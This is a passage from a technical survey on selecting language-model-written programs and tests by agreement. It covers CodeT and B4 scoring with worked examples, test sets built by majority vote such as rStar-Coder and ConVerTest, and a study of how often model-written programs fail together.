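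CodeT's way of combining programs and tests may matter less when the tests are better. In Sun and colleagues' comparison on GPT-3.5-Turbo, CodeT raised the share of HumanEval problems solved from 68.4% to 78.0%, but choosing the program that passed the most tests reached 80.5%. On MBPP, CodeT did better, with 71.9% solved compared with 68.6% when choosing by tests passed.

Much stronger models still write wrong tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, write test suites for software projects from the specification alone. A correct program written by a human passed only 56% of the suites from Fable 5 and 30% of those from GPT-5.6. One wrong test makes a correct program fail the whole suite, so the share of individual tests that were wrong could be much smaller than the share of suites failed. CodeT counts tests one at a time,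 so it can still use the correct tests in a suite that contains wrong ones. But Fable 5's suites rejected only 13% of the wrong programs, an estimate based on just seven projects.

*Accepted but Wrong* (2026) concluded that a test writer's ability probably matters more than its independence from the model that wrote the code. The paper studied programs that models had repaired after a change in a software library. A model that misread the library's release notes tended to write tests that agreed with its misreading, but models' own tests still let through fewer of their wrong repairs (16.1%) than tests from other models did (18.7%). This fits the 2022 results, where weaker models gained from tests by code-davinci-002, which was a better model as well as a different one. Someone using CodeT with a weak model should therefore probably have the strongest model available write the tests.

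## B4: estimating which solutions and tests are correct

*B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) derives a selector from probability theory, whereas CodeT uses rules of thumb. (Different people named Chen led the two projects.) Like CodeT, B4 uses only the passing matrix. It looks for the most probable way to label every program and test as correct or incorrect, given the results in that matrix.

### Four unknown rates

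B4 uses a simple statistical model of how a passing matrix arises. A correct program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one, while a wrong program may pass or fail either kind. The rest of the model depends on four rates that a tester would not know. Chen and colleagues used trusted answers to measure these rates for CodeGen's programs and tests on HumanEval.

| Rate | Meaning | Approximate value for CodeGen |
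|---|---|---|
| θ_x | how often a program is correct | 0.2 |
| θ_y | how often a test is correct | 0.3 |
| θ₁ | how often a wrong program passes a correct test | 0.4 |
| θ₀ | how often a wrong program passes an incorrect test | 0.1 |

A wrong program often passes a correct test, because the test may not trigger the program's fault. It should rarely pass an incorrect test, because it would have to produce the same wrong output that the test expects.

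The model makes two independence assumptions. Given the rates, whether each program or test is correct is independent of whether the others are. Given the rates and these correctness labels, each pass or fail by a wrong program is independent of the others.

### From labels to a score

For *N* programs and *M* tests, the score of a labelling takes five steps to derive.

1. Check that the labelling is possible. Every program labelled correct must pass exactly the tests labelled correct.
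2. Find the probability of the labels. If *k* programs and *m* tests have the label "correct", it is (θ_x)ᵏ (1−θ_x)ᴺ⁻ᵏ (θ_y)ᵐ (1−θ_y)ᴹ⁻ᵐ.
3. Find the probability of the results, given the labels. The labels already determine how the correct programs do, so only the wrong programs matter. If they pass correct tests *a* times and fail them *b* times, and pass incorrect tests *c* times and fail them *d* times, it is θ₁ᵃ (1−θ₁)ᵇ θ₀ᶜ (1−θ₀)ᵈ.
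4. Multiply the two. By Bayes' theorem, the result is proportional to the posterior, which is the probability of the labelling given the matrix.
5. Average over all possible values of the four rates, since nobody knows them. This requires a prior for each rate, which sets how much weight each value receives.

The last step involves four integrals. To make them computable, Chen and colleagues chose Beta priors, which weight each value of a rate θ in proportion to θᵅ⁻¹ (1−θ)ᵝ⁻¹. The expressions in steps 2 and 3 have the same form, so the exponents simply add. Each integral then becomes a Beta function, which for whole numbers is

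B(*u*, *v*) = (*u*−1)! (*v*−1)! / (*u*+*v*−1)!

A Beta prior therefore acts like evidence collected in advance, with α−1 successes and β−1 failures. The final score multiplies four Beta functions, which gives B4 its name:

B(*a*+1, *b*+1) × B(*c*+1, *d*+β₀) × B(*k*+α, *N*−*k*+1) × B(*m*+α, *M*−*m*+1).

A hundred programs and a hundred tests can be labelled correct or incorrect in 2²⁰⁰ ways, but step 1 rules out nearly all of them. The correct programs must all belong to one consensus set, and the correct tests are the ones that this set passes. Chen and colleagues also assume that if one program in a set is correct, they all are. B4 therefore computes only one score per consensus set and returns a program from the highest-scoring set. With 400 programs and 400 tests, this takes about 0.6 seconds.

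The tester chooses β₀ and α. The parameter β₀ expresses how rarely wrong programs pass incorrect tests. The prior mean of θ₀, the probability of such a pass, is 1/(1+β₀), which is 9% when β₀ is 10 and 0.01% when β₀ is 10,000. The parameter α sets how strongly larger consensus sets are favored, a preference similar to CodeT's. An α of 1,000 literally means that about 99.9% of programs and tests are correct, but CodeGen's real figures were about 20% for programs and 30% for tests, so α works better as a preference for large sets than as an estimate. The prior for θ₁ is flat because the measured values spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1.

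### When simpler rules should work

Chen and colleagues also used the model to analyse CodeT and the simpler rule of picking the program that passes the most tests.

Counting passed tests works well when there are many correct tests, because wrong programs then fail enough of them to score lower than the correct programs. The chance that every wrong program scores lower approaches 1 exponentially as the number of correct tests grows. But it approaches 0 as the number of wrong programs grows, because at least one becomes more likely to match or beat the correct programs' score by chance. If each wrong program has an independent 1% chance of doing so, at least one in a group of a hundred will succeed 63% of the time.

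For CodeT, the outcome depends on how common the correct programs are. Let θ′ be the chance that a random program is wrong and lands in one particular wrong consensus set. With enough programs, the correct set beats that one if

θ_x × (tests the correct set passes) > θ′ × (tests the wrong set passes).

As the number of programs grows, CodeT's chance of choosing the wrong set approaches 0 if this inequality holds and 1 if it is reversed. CodeT therefore needs a fairly high share of correct programs, but with that share it handles a large pool better than counting tests does.

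Simulations with the rates in the table above showed the same pattern. As Chen and colleagues added programs, CodeT improved and counting tests got worse. B4 beat both throughout, but it had an advantage because the simulated data followed B4's assumptions.

### Gains with real programs and tests

The real experiments used Codex, CodeGen and three newer open models on HumanEval and MBPP, with 100 programs per problem. They also used Codex on APPS, with 50 programs per problem. Chen and colleagues left out problems where a model's programs were all right or all wrong, because selection makes no difference there. The table shows the percentage of the remaining problems solved. B4 used β₀ = 100,000 and α = 1,000.

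| Problems and model | Random program | Most tests passed | Consensus set with most programs | CodeT | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, CodeGen | 32.5 | 28.6 | 44.8 | 51.5 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval, Codex | 39.2 | 57.8 | 55.0 | 71.7 | 73.1 |
| HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder | 65.3 | 58.2 | 80.4 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| MBPP, Codex | 55.1 | 70.5 | 71.9 | 80.0 | 81.3 |
| APPS introductory, Codex | 36.2 | 46.4 | 41.6 | 59.5 | 63.7 |
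| APPS interview, Codex | 15.6 | 26.0 | 14.7 | 36.0 | 40.8 |
| APPS competition, Codex | 7.9 | 16.8 | 3.1 | 17.3 | 25.2 |

With these settings, B4 averaged 2.7 percentage points more than CodeT across the 13 combinations of model and problem set. The average gain was 5.6 points on APPS, 2.9 on HumanEval and 0.8 on MBPP. The largest gain was on the hard competition problems, where B4 solved 24.0% and CodeT 16.0%. Chen and colleagues report relative improvements of 6.1% to 7.5% for the three settings they tried, and 10.1% to 12.0% on problems where fewer than half the programs were correct.

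The results for the simpler rules broadly fit the theory. With CodeGen, most of whose tests were wrong, counting passed tests did worse than choosing at random. Picking the set with the most programs also did worse than random on the competition problems, where only 7.9% of programs were right.

B4's lead over CodeT may be somewhat inflated. The B4 paper defines CodeT's score as the plain product, although the CodeT paper had reported better results with the square root. The B4 paper also studies the effects of β₀ and α on the same benchmarks used to measure the gains.

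With a newer model, B4 had no advantage over counting the tests each program passes. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-235B write ten programs and ten test suites per problem. On a set of quantum-programming problems, counting, which picks the program with the highest average pass rate, solved 63.2%, compared with 60.6% for B4 and 52.7% for a random choice. Counting also did better on hard problems that use many software libraries (35.4% to 33.2%), and the two tied at about 25% on programming puzzles. Menet and colleagues argue that rules like B4's do worse because they require exact matches, whereas one odd test barely changes a program's pass rate.

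### Five programs, five tests and one misreading

Suppose a task asks for the number of days from one date to another, and the first date should not be counted. Three of five programs wrongly count both dates, and three of five tests expect that result. The two ways of counting differ by one day on every input, so each program passes only the tests that expect its way of counting.

| | Three tests that count both dates | Two correct tests |
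|---|---|---|
| Three programs that count both dates | 9 passes | 6 failures |
| Two correct programs | 6 failures | 4 passes |

CodeT gives the incorrect side a score of 3 × 3 = 9 and the correct side 2 × 2 = 4, so it returns an incorrect program.

For B4, β₀ and α are both 10 here, as in the paper's worked example. This reflects a belief that wrong programs pass incorrect tests only about 9% of the time. There are two labellings to compare.

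- If the larger side is correct, then *k* = *m* = 3. The other two programs fail the "correct" tests six times and pass the "incorrect" ones four times. The score is B(1, 7) × B(5, 10) × B(13, 3) × B(13, 3) = 7.66 × 10⁻¹².
- If the smaller side is correct, then *k* = *m* = 2. The other three programs fail the correct tests six times and pass the incorrect ones nine times. The score is B(1, 7) × B(10, 10) × B(12, 4) × B(12, 4) = 5.19 × 10⁻¹⁵.

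B4 therefore chooses the wrong side too, by about 1,477 to 1. Its preference for large sets accounts for a factor of 16. The other factor, about 92, comes from the prior for θ₀. Under the true labelling, wrong programs passed incorrect tests nine times out of nine, and this prior makes the probability of that about 1 in 92,000. The false labelling requires only four such passes, which have a probability of about 1 in 1,000 under the same prior.

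Even with completely flat priors, the odds are 2 to 1 for the wrong side. They rise to about 7 × 10²⁰ to 1 with β₀ at 10,000 and α at 1,000, one of the settings from the experiments.

The model gives the nine passes such a low probability because it treats them as independent, when a single misreading produced them all. Given the labels and the rates, it cannot represent a cause that several programs and tests share. Raising the expected value of θ₀ would not make the model choose the right labelling, because even if wrong programs always passed incorrect tests, both labellings would explain the results equally well and the preference for large sets would still select the wrong one.

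Chen and colleagues acknowledge that programs with similar errors may have correlated results, and leave this to future research. They also recognise that misreadings can raise θ₀, but they suggest using a larger β₀ in response, which is backwards because a larger β₀ expresses a stronger belief that θ₀ is close to zero.

The same assumption weakens their condition for CodeT. Suppose 40% of programs are correct and θ₀ and θ₁ are both 10%. Under the model, only 0.05% of programs would be wrong and pass exactly the three misread tests, so CodeT should succeed on this task. But in the example, 60% of programs are wrong and pass exactly those tests.

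ACES, the later method that checks tests against each other, also assumes that a program's results on different tests are independent once we know whether the program is correct. Sun and colleagues prove a guarantee for its simpler version that holds only if the tests favour correct programs on average, and here three of the five favour wrong ones. On this matrix, the simpler version gives every test a weight of zero, so it cannot choose between the programs. With six tests based on a misreading and four correct ones, it would choose the wrong programs.

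### Would an exact calculation help?

B4 applies its own model only approximately. It labels whole consensus sets as correct, although one program in a set could be correct while another passed the same tests by luck. It also looks for the single most probable labelling. To choose one program, it is better to add up, for each program, the probabilities of all the labellings in which it is correct. *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, November 2026) derives an easily computed formula for this sum and examines when using it changes which program is chosen.

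B4 can rank programs differently from the exact calculation in a very small case. Suppose there are four programs and two tests. One program fails both tests, two pass only the second, and one passes both. With flat priors, B4 ranks the program that fails both tests equal to the one that passes both, and narrowly ahead of the other two. The exact calculation gives each of those other two a 36% chance of being correct and each of the tied programs 27%.

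Cai then compared the two calculations on 807 passing matrices from earlier work and 1,345 from a separate archive. With the three settings that Chen and colleagues used, both calculations always led to the same choice. Cai also tried 80 combinations of β₀ and α from the range that *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searches when it uses ten labelled problems to readjust B4 during training.

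| Matrices | Comparisons | Choice changed | Better | Worse | Equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 807 from earlier work | 64,560 | 67 | 9 | 19 | 39 |
| 1,345 from a separate archive | 107,600 | 85 | 4 | 5 | 76 |

The choice changed in about one comparison in a thousand, only when α was 100 or less, and these changes did more harm than good. For the second archive, the average effect on success ranged from a loss of 0.07 percentage points to a gain of 0.04, depending on the settings. The comparisons are not independent, because each matrix appears 80 times. The correctness check in the second archive also used at most eight hidden tests per problem. In 774 of the 1,345 cases, no program passed them all, so no selector could have succeeded.

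Cai also proved a limit on how much the exact calculation can change B4's scores. In the example with the dates, the exact calculation can multiply the right side's score by at most 15/11, or about 1.4, but the right side is behind by a factor of 1,477.

A further proof shows that some errors are unavoidable for any selector that uses only the passing matrix. Cai describes two situations, each with two tests. In the first, both tests and nearly all the programs are correct. In the second, both tests and nearly all the programs are wrong, the wrong programs usually pass the tests, and the few correct programs fail both. With suitable rates, each possible matrix has the same probability in both situations. A selector must therefore make the same choices in both, and its two success rates cannot add up to more than 100%.

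A tester needs information from outside the matrix to tell such cases apart. Menet and colleagues measured how much that information can help by letting Qwen3-235B revise its programs over ten rounds of test results. On the problems that use many libraries, it reached 63.8% with the official tests but only 33.1% with tests it wrote itself. On the quantum-programming problems, the figures were 72.3% and 56.2%. On the puzzles, whose descriptions usually include worked examples, it reached 72.1% with either set of tests.

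Menet and colleagues attribute these gaps to ambiguous descriptions. They prove that, in their model of the process, more rounds of testing cannot remove the loss from ambiguity. Consistent with this, when they added a plain-language account of the official tests, including any examples, to the quantum problems, the improvement over ten rounds with the model's own tests rose from 3.2 to 7.1 percentage points. Poor test writing may still explain some of the gap.

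## Building test sets from the outputs most candidate programs share

CodeT and B4 use agreement to pick one program for one task. Researchers also use agreement to create reusable tests. They generate inputs, run many candidate programs on them, and record an output as the expected one if enough programs return it. Anyone who later trains or grades a model with the test treats that output as correct. Training a model to program takes many thousands of hard problems with tests. Contest sites don't publish most of their tests, and a problem invented by a model comes with no correct program to run.

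### rStar-Coder and its sixteen programs

*rStar-Coder* (2025) describes a dataset of 418,000 contest-style problems from a team led by Microsoft. Human experts wrote about 38,000 of them, each with a reference solution, which the team ran on new inputs to get the expected outputs. The rest come from about 1.57 million problems that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote, each modeled on an expert's problem and solution. The team used agreement to find the expected outputs for these generated problems, some of which were unsolvable.

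1. GPT-4o writes an input generator and a validator for each problem, as the model did in OpenAI's olympiad system. This generator takes the size of the input as a setting.
2. The system runs the generator at sizes from 1 to 100,000 and keeps the inputs that the validator accepts.
3. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, writes 16 programs for the problem.
4. The system runs all 16 on at least 50 of the inputs. If at least 60% of them return the same outputs on every input, it stores those outputs and keeps the programs that gave them. Otherwise it discards the problem.

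With 16 programs, a 60% threshold requires at least ten to agree. For problems invented from harder Codeforces problems (rated above 1600), the team lowered the threshold to 40%, or at least seven programs. About 381,000 of the invented problems, or 24%, remained.

The team calls this mutual verification, because it treats the agreement as evidence for both the outputs and the programs. It argues that wrong programs are unlikely to produce the same wrong outputs across so many inputs. Many inputs do help separate programs that make different mistakes, but not programs that misread the task in the same way.

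A misreading shared by enough programs passes the threshold just as a correct reading does. If each of the 16 programs independently has the same chance of behaving in a particular way, the binomial formula gives the chance that enough of them do so to meet the threshold.

| Chance that one program behaves this way | At least 10 of 16 do | At least 7 of 16 do |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | over 99% |
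| 60% | 53% | 94% |
| 40% | 6% | 47% |
| 20% | under 0.1% | 3% |

If QwQ-32B solves a problem correctly in 40% of its attempts, lowering the threshold to seven raises the chance that the correct programs reach it from 6% to 47%. The chance rises equally for programs that share a mistake, if that mistake appears in 40% of the attempts. At this threshold, a correct group and a wrong group can both qualify.

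### How accurate the stored outputs are

The Microsoft team checked the majority output of QwQ-32B's programs against the reference solution's output on 3,150 inputs from 64 of the expert-written problems. The two outputs matched 96.8% of the time. When GPT-4o wrote inputs and outputs directly, only 12.7% of the outputs were right.

This comparison does not show how much the voting contributed, because the model also changed and the outputs came from running a program instead of from predictions. Running a program probably matters a great deal when an input has thousands of numbers.

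The 96.8% also measures individual tests, while a program normally has to pass all of a problem's tests. If all the errors fell on a few problems that QwQ-32B had misread, about two of the 64 problems would have useless tests. If the errors were scattered at random, about 80% of sets of 50 tests would contain at least one wrong output, which is enough to reject a correct program. Shared misreadings should make the errors more concentrated in a few problems, but misreading a special case affects only some of a problem's tests.

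Accuracy could well be lower on the invented problems. Experts wrote the 64 problems in the sample for real contestants, whereas the ones GPT-4o invented may be ambiguous or impossible to solve.

The inputs matter too, because small ones give wrong programs few chances to differ. When the team asked GPT-4o for inputs, none had a size above 1,000. The team then built two versions of a dataset from 150,000 invented problems, with the same voting rule but different inputs, and trained a model on each. The model trained with the generator's inputs solved 44.6% of LiveCodeBench, and the other solved 42.9%.

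The stored outputs were good enough to be useful. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 17.4% of LiveCodeBench before training, 46.8% after training on the invented problems alone, 49.7% after training on the expert-written ones alone, and 57.3% after training on both. In this experiment, the model learned by imitating QwQ-32B's programs, and the tests only filtered those programs. A wrong test may do more damage when it directly determines a reward.

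### Programs that a judge has already accepted

Li and colleagues, who built AlphaCode, also used agreement to add tests to their CodeContests dataset. They altered existing inputs at random and kept a new test when programs that a contest judge had accepted gave the same output. In earlier datasets, 30% to 60% of the programs that passed all the tests were wrong, compared with 4% in CodeContests.

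This agreement has support beyond the vote itself, because each accepted program had passed official tests that would probably have exposed a shared misreading. QwQ-32B's 16 programs for an invented problem have not been checked against official tests.

Agreement on an output is only good evidence that it is correct if the input obeys the problem's rules. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checked 1.18 million of the added tests with model-written validators and found that only 67.1% had valid inputs. *CodeHacker* (2026) reports about 71% for a sample of 2,000 problems.

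Suppose a problem asks for an order in which to do some jobs, where certain jobs must come before others. A random change to an input could make two jobs depend on each other, so no order works. Several accepted programs might still print the same meaningless answer, and the test would enter the dataset. Another correct program could crash on that input and fail the test.

Wang and colleagues also ran 1.72 million real submissions on 10,166 of the problems. For more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. Wang and colleagues blame invalid inputs and the lack of checkers for problems with several right answers. This is compatible with the 4% that Li and colleagues reported, because tests that reject almost everything let very few wrong programs through.

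In *CodeContests+*, models write a generator, a validator and a checker for each problem, but the expected outputs come from a known correct solution. Wang and colleagues trained one 32-billion-parameter model on the problems with the most accurate new tests and another on the original dataset. The first model solved 81.2% of medium LiveCodeBench problems and 34.0% of hard ones, compared with 78.6% and 32.9% for the second.

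### Using agreement to throw tests away

*Consistency Meets Verification*, from February 2026, describes ConVerTest, which generates complete tests and then tries to remove the wrong ones. The model first writes test stubs, which contain an input and a function call but no expected output. It completes each stub several times, and the system keeps the most common completion. Separately, the model drafts programs, generates and answers questions about each draft, and revises it.

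The system then runs every program on every test and uses the square-root version of CodeT's score to pick one program. It effectively treats this untrusted program as the reference implementation, keeping the tests that the program passes and discarding the others.

The researchers tried three models on two sets of Python tasks. They called a test valid if the real reference implementation passed it. The last column below is an estimate from their published figures.

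| Tasks and model | Valid when written in one step | Valid after stubs and voting | Valid after the filter | Invalid tests that the filter removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Gemma | 35% | 51% | 90% | about 90% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Qwen3-Coder | 62% | 76% | 91% | about 70% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, GPT-5 mini | 61% | 72% | 86% | about 60% |
| LBPP, Gemma | 38% | 53% | 84% | about 80% |
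| LBPP, Qwen3-Coder | 54% | 73% | 88% | about 65% |
| LBPP, GPT-5 mini | 70% | 77% | 84% | about 40% |

The filter kept 89% to 96% of the valid tests. It worked best on Gemma, the weakest model, and worst on GPT-5 mini's tests for LBPP, which had the fewest errors before filtering. The filter keeps an invalid test, one that the reference fails, only if the chosen program produces the same wrong output that the test expects. A stronger model makes fewer careless errors, so a larger share of its remaining errors may be misreadings that appear in both its programs and its tests.

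Removing parts of the system showed that the filter accounted for most of the gain in validity. For Qwen3-Coder on BigCodeBench-Hard, filtering one-step tests with unrevised programs raised validity from 62% to 86%, and the full system reached 91%. The other parts mattered more for finding faults. The full system's tests detected 67% of small faults planted in correct code, compared with 54% for the stripped-down version.

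*Consistency Meets Verification* reports a manual review of 100 invalid tests. Of these, 28 required behaviour that nobody had asked for, and in 19 the model had called a library incorrectly. Another 39 came from misunderstood logic, misread special cases or ambiguous descriptions, the errors that a program by the same model seems most likely to repeat. The paper acknowledges that the filter can fail when several wrong results agree.

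### Running code and tracing pseudocode

Obtaining the votes by different methods can make shared errors less common. *DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines two ways of predicting the output for a given input. In one, the model writes pseudocode (an informal outline of an algorithm), translates it into a program and runs the program. In the other, it writes separate pseudocode and works through it step by step in text. Each method supplies ten votes, which count double if all ten agree.

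The two methods tend to fail for different reasons. In one example, the pseudocode was right but the program did not sort a list of positions. In another, the task was to delete as few digits as possible from 2245047 to make it divisible by 25. The answer is two, leaving 22450. While tracing correct pseudocode, the model added a second zero that was not in the number and answered that no deletions were necessary.

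Han and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on 442 LiveCodeBench problems that ask for the output on a given input.

| How the system predicted the output | Correct |
|---|---|
| Direct guesses by the model | 74.2% |
| Running programs | 75.5% |
| Tracing pseudocode | 74.1% |
| Running programs and tracing programs | 77.4% |
| Tracing programs and tracing pseudocode | 73.6% |
| Running programs and tracing pseudocode (DuET) | 80.8% |

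Every row uses a vote. Combining the two kinds of tracing did not help, so the improvement probably comes from the difference between the methods and not just from extra votes. The double weighting added at most 0.7 points for any of six models on a smaller set.

On that smaller set, when GPT-4 Turbo had written a wrong program, running programs gave the right output 39.4% of the time, tracing pseudocode 53.9% and DuET 51.1%. When the program was right, DuET scored 97.3%, compared with 100% for running it. Tracing also became unreliable when a calculation took more than about 100 steps, so it could not be used to check the outputs for the largest inputs in *rStar-Coder*.

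Both methods still depend on one model's understanding of the task. Han and colleagues argue that writing several pieces of pseudocode reduces the risk of a common failure, but this works only if most of the pieces reflect a correct reading of the task.

They also used the predicted outputs to choose among 20 programs written by a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on easy LiveCodeBench problems. A random choice was right 33.9% of the time. Tests with directly guessed outputs raised this to 54.2%, and DuET's tests to 57.4%, but tests made only by running the model's own programs reached 48.6%. Such tests are wrong when most of the programs are wrong, and Han and colleagues suggest that they add little because they mostly repeat the outputs of the programs being compared.

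### How a shared mistake becomes permanent

Suppose ten of QwQ-32B's 16 programs for the largest-sum task print 0 whenever every number in the list is negative, and three of the 50 inputs are such lists. The ten programs agree on all 50 inputs, so the system stores their outputs, including the three wrong zeros. Although 94% of the stored outputs are right, every correct program fails the test set, while programs with this fault pass.

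The mistake is harder to find now than it was during the vote, when a tester could see that up to six programs disagreed, because the stored test contains only the winning output. If someone later evaluates a better model that handles negative lists properly, its programs will fail the test. If the tests supply a training reward, training will discourage the correct behaviour. Storing the vote count beside each output would help later users find the doubtful cases, although it would not reveal a mistake that all 16 programs shared.

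### Disputed problems and hard problems

Test builders who use accepted human programs still have to decide what to do when those programs conflict with new tests. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues faced this question in July 2026, when they rebuilt part of CodeContests to train models to write faster programs (*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*). A model wrote ten input generators per problem, each of which produced 15 inputs. The system ran up to ten accepted human programs on these inputs and kept each set of 15 if at least two programs gave identical outputs on all of them.

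They then ran the new tests on all the accepted programs. A failure could mean that the test was invalid, that the judge had accepted a faulty program, or that the problem had several right answers. In a sample of 257 problems, the new tests cut the average share of known wrong programs that passed from 8.3% to 2.1%, and the average pass rate of accepted programs from almost 100% to 90%.

Chambon and colleagues settled these conflicts with numerical limits. They removed a new correctness test if more than 20% of the accepted programs ran out of time on it, or if more than 40% crashed or gave a different output, but they capped the number of tests removed per problem. Accepted programs that failed the remaining tests no longer counted as correct. They discarded a problem if it lost more than 25% of its accepted programs, or if more than 5% of its known wrong programs still passed. This stage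 reduced the collection from 3,928 problems to 3,061.

Some of the conflicts exposed real bugs in accepted programs. On one problem, the new tests rejected 7% of the accepted programs, and a manual check confirmed that those programs had bugs. On another, they rejected 19%, apparently because the problem was hard and the original tests had missed many of its subtleties. The researchers kept both problems. On a third, nine of 11 accepted programs failed and no large group of tests agreed with a large group of programs, so the researchers removed the problem without deciding whether the tests or the programs were right.

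These limits can produce odd results when a valid test exposes a real bug. If 30% of the accepted programs have the bug, the test is kept but the problem is removed from the dataset because it has lost too many programs. If 50% have it, the test looks invalid and is removed, provided there are few other tests like it. The problem can then stay in the dataset, with the buggy programs still counted as correct. The problem can also stay if no generator triggers the bug.

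This affects hard problems more because they have more special cases that accepted programs can get wrong. Chambon and colleagues warn that aggressive filtering could leave mostly problems whose original tests were already adequate, from which a model could learn little. They set the limits after studying individual cases, to avoid losing too many difficult problems.

The threshold in *rStar-Coder* has a similar effect, since correct programs are less likely to reach it on problems that QwQ-32B often gets wrong. Only 7% of the invented problems based on the informatics olympiad survived, against 33% of those based on the contest site AtCoder. Disagreement also has causes other than difficulty, since 34% of those based on the USA Computing Olympiad survived. The 16 programs can disagree because a problem is unsolvable or because it is hard, and it is impossible to tell from the vote alone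 which kind the system has discarded.

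## How often model-written programs fail together: a study of 224 problems

Choosing a program or an output by agreement works best when wrong programs fail on different inputs. The 2026 repetition of the Launch Interceptor experiment measured how often coding agents' programs fail together, but for only one specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 224 programming problems, with enough programs per problem to separate the effects of the model, the programming language and the wording of the request.

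### Choosing the problems, programs and tests

The problems came from PROBE, a collection of 1,651 contest problems, each with solutions by people and 150 programs by language models. The researchers wanted problems that models often get partly right, so they ran each problem's 150 programs on its tests. They dropped 824 problems as too hard because fewer than half of the programs passed at least a third of the tests. They dropped 342 as too easy because more than half of the programs passed at least 95% of the tests. They also dropped 255 whose human solutions averaged fewer than 50 lines and six that allowed more than one correct output.

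They built new tests for the remaining 224 problems. One agent running on GPT-5 mini wrote scripts to generate inputs, another checked the inputs against the problem's rules, and the expected outputs came from human-written solutions. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and, on average, 20.6 edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size.

Twelve models then wrote new programs in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. The models ranged from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open model, to GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers used three prompts: a plain request, one that encouraged the model to reason step by step, and one that asked for an unconventional solution. Each combination of model, language and prompt produced five programs, or 900 per problem.

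A program had to pass three basic tests to enter the comparison, much as the student programs of 1986 had to pass an acceptance test. Of all programs, 40.8% failed this step, 40.2% passed every test, and 19.0% passed the basic tests but failed others. The analysis of coincident failures covers only the last group, because programs that passed every test have no failures to compare.

### Counting coincident failures against chance

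If one program fails *F*ᵢ of *T* tests and another fails *F*ⱼ, and their failures are unrelated, the expected number of tests that both fail is

*F*ᵢ*F*ⱼ / *T*.

Suppose there are ten tests, and one program fails four of them while the other fails five. Each of the first program's four failures has a 5 in 10 chance of falling on a test that the second also fails, so the expected overlap is two. If the programs in fact share all four failures, the overlap is two more than expected. To judge whether that is a lot, Nogueira and colleagues divide the excess by its standard deviation. With *O* for the observed overlap,

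*Z* = (*O* − *F*ᵢ*F*ⱼ/*T*) / √(*F*ᵢ*F*ⱼ(*T*−*F*ᵢ)(*T*−*F*ⱼ) / (*T*²(*T*−1))).

In the example the standard deviation is 0.82, so *Z* is about 2.4.

On ordinary tests, the average *Z* was 2.04, and 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, the average was 3.39, and 71.8% of pairs did.

The jump in average *Z* from 2.04 to 3.39 exaggerates how much more strongly failures correlate on edge cases, because *Z* grows with the number of tests. It equals the correlation between the two programs' failures multiplied by √(*T*−1), where *T* is the number of tests. An average of 2.04 over ten tests corresponds to a correlation of 0.68. With 20.6 tests, the same correlation would give a *Z* of about 3.0, and the observed 3.39 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77. A given correlation also reaches significance more easily with more tests, which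 may account for some of the rise from 65.9% to 71.8%.

*Z* is also only a rough guide when there are few failures. If two programs each fail one test out of ten, there is a 10% chance that they fail the same one by luck. When they do, *Z* is 3.0, which would normally correspond to a chance of about one in 740.

A more basic problem is that the formula treats every test as equally likely to cause a failure. Eckhardt and Lee showed that when some inputs are harder than others, even programs written in isolation fail together more often than the formula predicts. Nogueira and colleagues analysed edge cases separately for this reason, but tests within each group still vary in difficulty. Their figures therefore cannot separate the overlap caused by hard tests from the overlap caused by tendencies the models share.

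### Models, languages and prompts

The choice of model had the largest effect. On ordinary tests, *Z* was 0.36 lower for programs from different models than for programs from the same model, and on edge cases it was 0.78 lower. Changing the prompt changed *Z* by only 0.03, even though one of the prompts asked for unconventional solutions. Programming language had a moderate effect. Pairs of Python programs had an average *Z* of 2.34, compared with 1.88 for pairs of one Python and one Java program. The researchers suggest that Python programs rely on the same high-level libraries, which leaves fewer ways to go wrong.

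Individual pairs of models varied much more than these averages suggest. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest *Z*, at 0.80, while two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, had the highest, at 2.40. These values correspond to correlations of about 0.27 and 0.80.

Programs that look different can still fail together. On a scale of code similarity from 0 to 1, pairs of C++ programs by the same model averaged 0.76, and pairs by different models averaged 0.55. But most of this difference came from surface features such as recurring templates, and the way data moved through the programs varied less.

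### How much of the possible gain voting achieved

Nogueira and colleagues then simulated majority votes among three or five programs. A group passes a test if more than half of its programs pass, and it counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five, so voting among five programs removed about a quarter of the failures.

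The figure of 0.88 is hard to reconcile with the study's counts, in which about 68% of the programs compared (40.2 out of 59.2) passed every test. The reliability figures give every problem equal weight, which may explain part of the difference, but their absolute values should still be read with some caution.

To find out how much correlated failures had cost, the researchers defined redundancy effectiveness:

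(gain from voting) / (gain that voting would achieve if failures were independent).

Both gains are measured relative to the average reliability of the group's own members. Suppose three programs are run on ten tests, and the first passes all ten while the other two fail one each.

1. One program in three passes everything, so average individual reliability is 0.33.
2. A majority fails a test only if the second and third programs both fail it. If failures are independent, the chance of this is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, on each test. The group passes all ten tests with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90. The possible gain is 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57.
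3. If the two programs in fact fail different tests, the group passes everything and the gain is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67. If they fail the same test, the group is unreliable and the gain is −0.33.

A single group's ratio can therefore be above one or below zero, so the researchers divide the total gain over many groups by the total possible gain. If the two faulty programs failed different tests in six of ten such groups, effectiveness would be 0.47.

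The study's overall figures were 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. The next table compares mixed groups, which use at least two models, languages or prompts, with groups whose programs all share one.

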